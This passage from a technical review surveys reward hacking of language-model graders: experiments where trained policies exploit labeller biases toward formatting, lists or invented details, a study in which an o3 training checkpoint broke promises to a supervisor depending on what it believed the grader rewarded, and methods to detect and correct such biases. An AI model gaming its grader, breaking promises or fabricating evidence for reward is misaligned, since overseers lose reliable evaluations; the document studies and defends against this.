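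The policy had not learned the facts. In a check of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the policy's answers, but only 6.7% of all the answers contained the correct one. About 85% of the accepted answers did not contain it. (The post's opening summary gives the 6.7% as a share of accepted answers, but its table contradicts this.) Su does not explain why the acceptance rate was 31.3% in this check when the training curve showed about 95%. GPT-4o gave nearly the same result in five repeated runs, so chance doesn't explain why it accepted wrong answers.

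The policy's answers had become longer, with headings, bullet points and invented background sections. To test whether this style caused the high scores, Su asked GPT-4o to add structure to models' answers without changing their content. The untrained model's score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The hacking policy gained 10 points on SimpleQA but lost 4 on HotpotQA. When a different model did the rewriting, the hacking policy lost slightly on both. The rewriting may have changed some content, but the results are consistent with the hacking policy already using much of the formatting GPT-4o favours.

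This happened even though the labeller could see the correct answers. Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and has not seen the problem again. That is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because the problem had appeared in only one of the original 16 runs.

### The labeller's ability or its lead over the policy

Researchers disagree about what determines how quickly and how far a policy exploits its labeller. Some think it depends on how capable the labeller is relative to the policy, so a labeller that works today could fail once the policy improves. Others think the labeller's own ability matters most, regardless of the policy.

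Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) favour the gap account in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they write that hacking worsens when the labeller is weaker than the policy. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the labeller. The reward rose while accuracy peaked and then fell. When they stopped the labeller from reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, hacking came sooner. But either account could explain this result, because the policy stayed the same and so the change made the labeller weaker both in absolute terms and relative to the policy.

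*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees. Each player has a chess-style rating, and the difference between the ratings predicts how often each wins. A player with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time. However, the games used finished models and involved no training against a judge. In the debate game, which is the closest to labelling, judges improved as their general ability rose, while stronger debaters gained almost nothing. This result also fits the view that the labeller's own ability matters most.

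Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the accounts by pairing different policies and labellers. Policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters trained on grade-school mathematics with eight labellers that saw no reference answer, in 12 combinations. The labeller's ability is its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The labeller's lead combines this with the policy's accuracy:

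lead = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

The depth of hacking measures how far the false-acceptance rate has moved from its starting value towards 100%. A rise from 27% to 86% covers about 0.8 of the possible distance. Wang chose two pairs of combinations in advance. In each pair, according to the gap account, the combination with the larger lead should take at least as long to exploit.

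| Pair | Policy | Labeller | Lead | AUC | Steps to reach a depth of 0.5 | Final depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both pairs, the policy facing the less able labeller exploited it sooner and more heavily, even though that policy was weaker and the labeller had a larger lead over it.

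Across all 12 combinations, a higher AUC went with shallower hacking (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between lead and depth was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. But the interval for the difference between the two correlations just reached zero, so these 12 combinations don't establish that AUC is the better predictor. For a given policy, the lead is the AUC on another scale minus a constant, so only the contrast between the two policies can separate the two measures. Neither measure was clearly correlated with the speed of hacking.

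The experiment provides the least evidence about the case that most worries Kenton and colleagues, a labeller clearly weaker than its policy. Only one labeller was smaller than the policy it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did (58.5% against 61%). Its results showed no sign of a gap effect, but it also came from a different model family, and family made a large difference elsewhere. Among labellers with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the final depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

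These runs also differed from those of Gao and colleagues in that the policy's accuracy did not clearly improve early on. Even the best combination gained less than 4 percentage points on held-out problems, while the labellers accepted more and more answers, much as in Zhou's experiments on convincing wrong answers. Rewards based on the correct answers raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so a better reward could have improved it. The 0.5B policy did not clearly improve even with correct rewards.

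Wang found that a static measure predicted the depth of hacking, whereas static accuracy was misleading in the experiments of Lyu and Liu. The kind of error may explain the difference. Wang's policies learned to write fluent solutions containing a mistake, which the labellers had accepted 16% to 56% of the time before training. A test on ordinary answers includes many such solutions, but few or none of the odd outputs that the policies in the other experiments learned to produce.

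### Acting on beliefs about the grader

None of these experiments shows whether the policy has learned a habit that happens to score well or has learned to adjust its behaviour to whatever it believes the grader rewards. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research call the second tendency reward-seeking. A model can hack rewards without reward-seeking, for example by skipping difficult software tests out of habit.

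Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test for it by changing a model's beliefs. They fine-tune two copies of the model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders reward a certain coding style while users or the developer prefer its opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. The measure, given in their companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), is

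grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

If the copies use the style 80% and 25% of the time, the gap is 55 percentage points towards the grader's preference. Stating that preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models may not believe it or may recognise the question as a test. Giving the copies opposite preferences also helps rule out that the articles only made one style more familiar.

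The researchers applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average grader gap tended to grow during training. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, changed comparatively little.

Another test measured the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

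| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the late stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A low rate of broken promises could therefore be because the model believed someone was grading its honesty, and it might behave differently if that belief changed.

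To check the method, the researchers applied it to models that others had trained to hack rewards. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's grader gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points. The gap rose much less for Kimi K2.5, which had also learned a weaker tendency to hack. Models trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership each showed their largest gap in favour of that authority on short programming tasks.

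The o3 results come from a single training run, and the trend varied between tests. The experiment also didn't compare different kinds of grader, so it doesn't show that rewards from language-model labellers caused the trend. But reward-seeking could change which labeller errors matter. The exposure measure assumes that a policy must write a wrongly rewarded answer before training can reinforce it. A policy that forms accurate beliefs about its labeller's preferences could write such answers deliberately, even if they were rare at the start. The researchers supplied the beliefs in their experiment, so it doesn't show how accurately a policy would work out a real labeller's biases for itself.

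## Finding biases before, during and after training

A developer can look for labelling errors by testing the labeller before training, checking the logs during training, and examining the finished model. Early checks are the easiest to act on because the developer can still change the reward, but they cover only the answers someone chose to test.

### Agreement with human labels

The usual first check measures how often the labeller agrees with human labels on the same answers, but a lenient labeller can score well on it. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on guidance from Google that describes this problem. If 95% of the answers in a test set are right, a labeller that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time, although it never catches an error. Google recommends measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, which would be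 zero for this labeller.

Correcting for chance agreement can change how good a result looks. Soumik's best configuration agreed with people on 71.0% of MT-Bench pairs, which corresponds to a kappa of only 0.549. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 36% of pairs.

Kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose a labeller accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half the answers in the test set are right, its kappa is 0.75. If 95% are right, its kappa is 0.55, although the labeller hasn't changed. Counting false acceptances and false rejections separately is more informative, and Mahmoud and colleagues did this when choosing labellers for their rubric experiments. The table compares four candidates with the majority verdict of the reference panel on science criteria. The figures are percentages of all verdicts.

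| Labeller | Agreement | Wrongly credited | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.5 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All four gave undeserved credit more often than they refused deserved credit, and the imbalance was greatest in the two weakest.

Even separate error rates can hide a serious fault if the errors are concentrated in one subject. Suppose a labeller sees 1,000 right answers, of which 20 concern one narrow subject. It rejects 18 of those 20 and only 20 of the other 980. Its overall false-rejection rate is 3.8%, but a policy that could earn a partial reward for abstaining might stop answering questions on that subject, as Llama did with the capitals of former states.

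Agreement also depends on which people supply the labels. In *Jury Duty*, Joty (2026) collected ratings of 626 pairs of images and prompts about food, fashion and architecture from annotators in the United States and mainland China. Annotators within each group were consistent with one another, but on one evaluation question the correlation between the groups was −0.12. Joty deliberately included contested cases, so ordinary tasks may divide people less. Joty recommends reporting a labeller's agreement with each group separately, because averaging them would hide which group's standards the labeller follows.

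### Agreement on newer models' answers

An agreement figure can go out of date when the answers being labelled change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this with olympiad-style mathematics problems. They divided nine open models into a weaker, mostly older group that solved 17% to 26% of the problems and a stronger group that solved 42% to 50%. They then used three training methods to fine-tune three models as labellers on pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the weaker group.

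All nine labellers were less accurate on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Outdated training data explains part of the loss, since labellers trained on the stronger group's answers judged those answers 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurately than labellers trained on the weaker group's. Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. The labellers also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training.

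The change can be much larger in open-ended work. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines a labeller that had agreed well with people in an earlier test of story quality. On newer stories, the labeller preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%), while people preferred it 55.2% of the time. The labeller combined five configurations, each of which strongly preferred reasoning models. Familiarity with the writing is an unlikely cause, because the reasoning models' stories were less predictable than the others to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judge models.

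A single measurement on the starting policy's outputs can go out of date during training. Repeating it on later outputs requires new human labels each time.

### Changing one feature at a time

Agreement figures show that a labeller makes errors but not what causes them. Paired edits, like the padding and markdown tests described earlier, can show the cause by changing one feature of an answer. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a bias towards a feature as

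bias strength = average of (reward with the feature − reward without it)

The average covers many prompts and pairs of answers. The feature counts as a bias only if people, or a model standing in for them, tend to prefer the version without it.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automated such tests for 12 biases, using a program to make the edits according to written principles. Zhou and colleagues also covered 12 types of bias and reported each labeller's susceptibility separately from its accuracy on the unedited pairs. Besides style, their list includes appeals to authority, claims that most people agree, and mentions of gender or race. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 were among the strongest labellers they tested, but both were still highly susceptible to several biases.

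The results depend on the prompts as well as the edits. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had almost no preference for lists across a broad mixture of prompts, with an average reward difference of 0.02. When users asked for a guide to an everyday task, the difference was 2.30. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with a list would then win about 91% of comparisons. A test on general prompts would have missed this bias, although lists may suit such guides.

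Two problems complicate the measurements. The model that makes the edit may change more than the intended feature, so Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used three rewriting models from different companies and checked whether the effect appeared across them. Verdicts also vary when the input stays the same. Zarei and colleagues ran the same comparison of summaries three times, and the share of verdicts that flipped when the summaries swapped places differed by 1.3 to 5.7 percentage points between runs, depending on the labeller and whether it could call a tie. A difference of a few points between two tests may therefore be chance, so a developer should measure this variation before interpreting the effect of an edit.

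Reading the labeller's explanations is a poor substitute for editing its input and checking whether the verdict changes. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared answers that carried invented labels, such as "Expert" or "LLM" for the source and 1950 or 2025 for the date. The labels influenced the verdicts, but the models did not acknowledge them as reasons.

### Counting rejected right answers by kind of question

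A paired edit can't find a gap in the labeller's knowledge, because the resulting errors depend on the subject of the question rather than a feature of the answer. A developer can look for such gaps by following Yue and Vance's advice to count rejections by kind of question. The developer collects questions with known answers, has the labeller judge correct responses to them at the threshold planned for training, and compares the rejection rates for different kinds of question.

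A test needs enough examples of each kind of right answer to distinguish bias from random error. If a labeller rejects 10% of right answers at random, and the test has three examples of each kind, the labeller will reject at least two for about 3% of kinds. With ten examples, the chance that it rejects seven or more of a given kind is below one in 100,000, so that result would be a clear warning of bias.

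The count depends on how the developer groups the questions. If Yue and Vance had sorted them only by form, they would have mixed the capitals of former states with those of present-day ones, and the average would have hidden much of the difference. The method also requires an answer key, so it works for factual questions but not for essays or advice. A developer could adapt it to open-ended tasks by using expert-approved responses, but this would cost much more.

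### Finding biases nobody listed

All these checks start from a feature or category that someone already suspects. Several newer methods instead search the labeller's verdicts for patterns.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) reverses the usual process of giving a labeller written principles. It starts with a set of recorded choices between answers and looks for a short list of at most n principles that would let a language model reproduce as many of the choices as possible. A model first proposes principles that could explain the choices. The program then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests how well each predicts the choices, and discards those that predict poorly. The resulting list can reveal an unwanted preference in plain words, but different principles may predict the same choices equally well, so a good match doesn't prove that the labeller used those principles.

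Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, use statistics to find the features. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks complex data down into simpler features, then learns 32 recurring differences, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and the researchers keep only descriptions that also fit new examples. Finally, they fit

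log-odds of choosing A = α + β × feature difference + γ × length difference

β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning among answers of equal length, and α and γ are also fitted to the data. In votes from LMArena, a public chatbot comparison site, answers with markdown formatting had a win rate 19 percentage points higher, and answers that refused a request had a win rate 31 points lower. In another dataset, Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower.

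Movva and colleagues also separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those it expresses. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the choices can't show whether the labeller prefers formality. An audit of recorded labels can therefore miss a bias that appears only once the policy starts to vary its tone.

The features captured about two-thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing, leaving some of the signal unexplained, and the results are correlations. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right, so the method is unsuitable for finding blind spots in knowledge. They studied human feedback, but the procedure needs only pairs of responses and the choices between them, so a developer could apply it to a labelling model's verdicts.

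*Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 paper by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, uses cases where human and model verdicts differ to find features that may bias the labeller. It then takes cases where the verdicts agree, edits the answers to add each feature, and counts how often the labeller reverses its verdict. The researchers started with 1,830 unanimous mismatches from five public datasets, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). The table shows the average reversal rate for each feature.

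| Feature added | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts when the researchers turned answers into comprehensive lists, and 36.6% in a separate test that changed their length. Some of those verdicts might have changed without an edit, so the figures may overstate the bias. The researchers also used a regression to subtract the estimated effects, which corrected about 31.8% of the shifts without retraining the labeller. The search starts from disagreements between people and labellers, so it can't find a bias they share.

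Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy search for biases without human labels. For each of 20 topics, a language model reads answers with their rewards and suggests features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Their program tests each suggestion with paired edits, keeps the features that the reward model rates highest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates lowest, and has a language model suggest variations on them. The researchers applied this to the Skywork model, which led a major benchmark for reward models at the time. Of the 17 candidates they put through a final test on new prompts, 10 passed.

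The strangest bias was the reward model's preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search that found it began with spelling errors, which lowered the reward, then moved on to repeated words and finally extra spacing, which raised it. More worryingly, in answers about events that had never happened, the reward model favoured an uncited quotation from a named official. Adding plausible invented details to such answers raised the average reward by 2.52, although Claude preferred the altered answers only 16% of the time. Training on this reward would encourage a policy to make up evidence.

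This search uses Claude's judgement in place of human judgement, so it misses any bias that Claude shares with the reward model. It may also report differences of taste as biases. For example, one of the ten confirmed biases was suggesting a mental health professional to users distressed by their belief in a conspiracy theory, which many people might consider good advice.

*BiasScope* (2026) uses a teacher model to add known biases to test answers, looks for errors that reveal further biases in the labeller, and then tests these. It used the results to build a harder version of JudgeBench, on which even strong labellers had error rates above 50%. Because the answers were built to exploit weaknesses, that figure doesn't estimate ordinary accuracy, but it may be a better guide to what a policy could find. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from explanations of individual scores. From 50 pairs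 scored by one reward model, it found six candidate biases that survived paired tests, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious wording and uncertainty stated in numbers.

### Reading the training log

Once training begins, the policy's outputs show which errors it is exploiting. Zhou's hidden comparison with an answer key and Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate can reveal inflated rewards, but they require correct answers or a panel of strong models. Wang and colleagues built the CHERRL environment with planted biases and tested whether a language-model agent, using only the training log, could find when reward hacking began.

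The agent sees each step's prompts, outputs, total scores and rubrics, but not how much of a score came from the planted bonus. It first compares early and late outputs to find a habit that has spread. It then writes code to count how often the habit appears, looks for the step where the count began to rise, and reads high-scoring outputs from around that step. The agent raises an alert only if a suspected habit passes these checks.

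The table compares its dates with CHERRL's reference dates, whose ranges across the 12 threshold settings are in brackets. The last column gives the dates from Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running an Opus model.

| Run | Reference step | Detection agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 |
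| Instructions, fixed layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 |
| Health, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 |
| Health, warm closing remarks | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 |

The detection agent's date was within 16 steps of the reference date in five of the six runs. In the sixth, it was 82 steps late but still inside the reference range. The agent's errors totaled 120 steps across the six runs, compared with 274 for Claude Code. Two simpler monitors that judged outputs one step at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs, even when one of them could see the scores. A warm closing remark looks harmless in a single answer and can be detected as a bias only by its growing frequency.

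These results come from a small policy and one planted bias per run, whereas a real labeller may have many overlapping biases. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would report hacking in a run that had none. Because the agent compares early and late outputs, it is better suited to dating a habit than to catching it immediately, and it could miss a habit that was already common when training began.

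### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap needs no outside judge. It measures whether the policy, when it can't see the rubric, has learned to write as it does when it can. At each checkpoint, the current policy writes ten answers to each of 300 test prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The program then calculates how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

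gap = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt and rubric)]

Here p is the probability that the policy assigns, and the logarithms are averaged per token so that long answers don't dominate. The gap is usually negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in its context. If the average log-probability is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the rubric has less effect on the probability.

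If the policy learns to meet the rubric, it should need the rubric less, and the gap between its ordinary answers and those it writes with the rubric in view should shrink. If it learns to trick the labeller instead, the gap may stop shrinking. This explanation fits the four main runs. The gap kept shrinking until the end with the stronger labeller, GPT-OSS-120B, but stopped shrinking or began to widen partway through with GPT-4o-mini.

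The correlation between the gap and the reference panel's reward was 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. Two measures that both rise early in training will tend to correlate, so the timing of their peaks is stronger evidence. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. GPT-4o-mini's own score peaked at or near the final checkpoint, so it did not show when the panel's reward was highest. A margin of 100 steps is wide, and a developer who relied on the gap could stop well before or after the best checkpoint.

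The gap can suggest when to stop training, but it doesn't identify the habit the policy has learned. It also uses the rubric as its standard, so it can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

### Tracing a habit back to a reward

A bias that escapes every earlier check may first appear as an odd habit in a released model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced one such habit to its source. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality.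 That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to check whether training had rewarded the words. Codex compared the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs on the same task that contained neither. One reward stood out. OpenAI had designed it to encourage the Nerdy personality, and it scored outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

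Comparing outputs for the same task removes differences between tasks, but not other differences between the outputs. An answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and this reward was meant to favour playfulness. A paired edit, which replaces only the creature words and scores the answers again, would show how much of the score difference came from those words.

OpenAI then tracked the words in training samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Later training could spread the habit further because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example text. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Investigators also found habitual mentions of raccoons,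 trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of the creatures and filtered those words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words.

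OpenAI refers only to a "reward signal" and doesn't say that a language-model grader produced it, so the case isn't a confirmed example of labeller bias. It is still good evidence that a rewarded quirk can spread beyond the setting where training rewarded it. The comparison that identified the reward would also work with a language-model labeller if the developer had kept the outputs and the separate scores that made up each reward.

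## Correcting a known bias in the labeller or the reward

Warning a labeller in its prompt about a feature it is known to favour usually changes little, and having it judge answers in both orders cancels only position bias. Other corrections change the labeller itself, the preference data, or the formula that turns verdicts into a reward. Each can reduce a measured bias, but it is harder to show that the trained policy improves, because a correction can go too far or lead the policy to exploit a different feature.

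### Retraining the labeller on counterexamples

A counterexample is a pair in which the worse answer has the feature that the labeller favours. Zhou and colleagues, who tested labellers for 12 biases, also generated such pairs for training. They took existing pairs of a better and a worse answer and had GPT-4o write more losing answers to each prompt. Each new answer read well and had one favoured feature, such as a confident tone or an impressive citation, but contained a subtle error. For biases triggered by something outside the answer, the researchers changed the context, for example by adding a claim that most people preferred the worse answer. GPT-4o then checked whether the original winner was still better, which removed 11.9% of the new examples.

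The researchers first retrained a labeller that writes out its reasoning. They trained it to imitate 100 GPT-4o explanations for each bias, then used GRPO with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. They also trained reward models to rate the good answer above the original bad one and all the new bad ones at once. The table compares these labellers with similar ones trained without the counterexamples.

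| Labeller | Counterexamples | Correct verdicts reversed by adding a bias | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with the bias added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | No | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | Yes | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores | No | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores | Yes | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores | No | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
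| Llama 3.1 8B, scores | Yes | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

The reward models in the "Yes" rows also used a different loss, but most of the difference came from the data. With the ordinary loss and the same counterexamples, the Qwen reward model reversed 14.4% of its correct verdicts. It reversed 29.6% when the extra losing answers came from OffsetBias, an older dataset that doesn't target each bias separately. On JudgeBench, the three labellers' accuracy was 2.6 to 4.0 points lower with the counterexamples than without them.

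The last column suggests that the correction may have gone too far. A labeller that ignored the added feature should be about as accurate with it as without it, but the retrained labellers were 5.0 to 6.5 points more accurate with it. In most of these tests the feature appears on the worse answer, as it did in training, so a labeller could do well by learning to penalize citations or confident wording. Part of the difference may come from how the test was built, since the researchers kept only altered pairs on which a strong model's choice still matched people's. A fairer test would also put the feature on the better answer, to check whether the labeller still chose that answer.

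*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to labellers that reward nearly empty responses, such as a colon or the word "Solution". Training the labellers on truncated answers as negative examples made them more robust.

### Balancing the preference data

A reward model can learn a bias from its training data if a feature appears more often in winning answers than in losing ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, the training data for many leading open reward models. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

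To measure how much models rely on these features, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to increase length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers also tested four reward models trained on the Skywork data, along with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models preferred the altered answer in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

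An imbalance in the data doesn't always produce a bias. Structure had the larger imbalance of the two features above, but the reward models disagreed with people least about it because people liked lists in these pairs too. They disagreed in roughly 15% of pairs for structure, compared with more than 50% for jargon and vagueness.

The researchers corrected the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial pairs of answers to the training data to weaken the link between a feature and winning. They selected pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. They then fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these new pairs and ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots.

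Out of 1,000 pairs that differ in structure, the structured answer wins 655 and loses 345. Adding 310 pairs in which it loses makes the totals equal, so structure alone no longer predicts the winner. Adding many more would teach the reward model to avoid structure.

After the correction, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the correction, the models favoured structure about as much as people did and sycophancy less than people did, so there was no excess to remove. People often enjoy flattery, so the human majority is a better standard for clarity than for sycophancy, and a developer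 may want a labeller that disagrees with people about sycophancy.

### Subtracting a feature from the reward

A developer can also leave the labeller alone and adjust its score. A length penalty uses

corrected reward = reward − λ × length

where λ (lambda) sets the strength. The developer can choose λ by hand or estimate how much reward the labeller gives for length and subtract that amount. Suppose the estimate is 0.2 points per 100 tokens. A 300-token answer that scored 1.9 drops to 1.3, and a 200-token answer that scored 1.8 drops to 1.4, so the shorter answer now wins.

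In 2024, Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced ODIN, which trains the reward model to give one score tied to length and another for quality. Language model training then uses only the quality score. Later methods correct reward models that are already trained. Zeyu Huang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracted it from the reward, while Fein and colleagues located a feature in the reward model's internal activations and removed its contribution.

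In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested these two later methods on five reward models. Instead of training a policy, they used each reward model to select the highest-scoring of several answers to a prompt, which takes less compute. The smooth-curve method appeared to work on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, where the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

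That correlation pools answers to different prompts, but in training a reward model chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter chat answers, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, all five favoured longer answers, and the same four did so more strongly than before. A correction that is right on average can therefore be too strong for one task and strengthen the bias on another. The quality of the selected chat answers fell in two settings and rose in two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points in one setting. The activation method did better, improving results for four of the five reward models.

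### Rewards with visible weights

An ordinary reward model gives a score without a breakdown by feature. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) instead used a rubric reward, which gives each behaviour its own visible weight. They turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 rubric items, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback, and used the 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each scored candidate answers on these items and separately ranked the same answers by the constitution. The researchers then found the weights that best predicted each model's rankings. Unlike the hand-set weights in the rubrics described earlier, these fitted weights show what the labeller favours in practice.

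Sycophancy is hard to score from an answer alone, because the model might have given the same answer without seeing the user's opinion. The grader compared each answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checked whether the substance changed. The weight on sycophancy in Gemma's fitted reward was positive, meaning that among answers with otherwise equal scores, Gemma tended to rank the more sycophantic one higher, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. Qwen's weight was close to zero and GPT-OSS's was negative.

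Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty. They used the new reward to choose the best answer to each prompt from a fixed pool, then fine-tuned the models on those answers. They asked each model to rate the same text from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. A stronger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The difference also shrank for arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. The user's opinion still had some effect on the ratings, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic answer a lower sycophancy score.

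The researchers also tried preventing such errors when fitting the weights, by requiring weights of zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones. This gave similar results without anyone having to notice the faulty weight first.

A rubric can also block a bias that its items cannot express. In another experiment, models recommended one of two jobs to a person whose name and pronouns suggested a gender. The researchers flipped a growing share of the preference labels to favour stereotyped recommendations. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias and also gave more stereotyped film recommendations. Policies trained with rubric rewards changed little, because the rubric records whether an answer treats people differently by gender but not which gender benefits. The bias could still enter through other rubric items that correlate with the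 stereotype.

The policies in these experiments had little opportunity to exploit the reward because every answer came from a fixed pool. They couldn't try new outputs and repeat the ones the grader overrated, as policies did in the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. Adjusting one weight can also affect other behaviour. Raising the weight on helpfulness made some models' answers more politically liberal, though changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness. Rubric Dropout, which randomly ignores criteria during training, also limits reliance on any single criterion, but it doesn't correct a weight that has the wrong sign.

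### Limiting how far a bias can move a score

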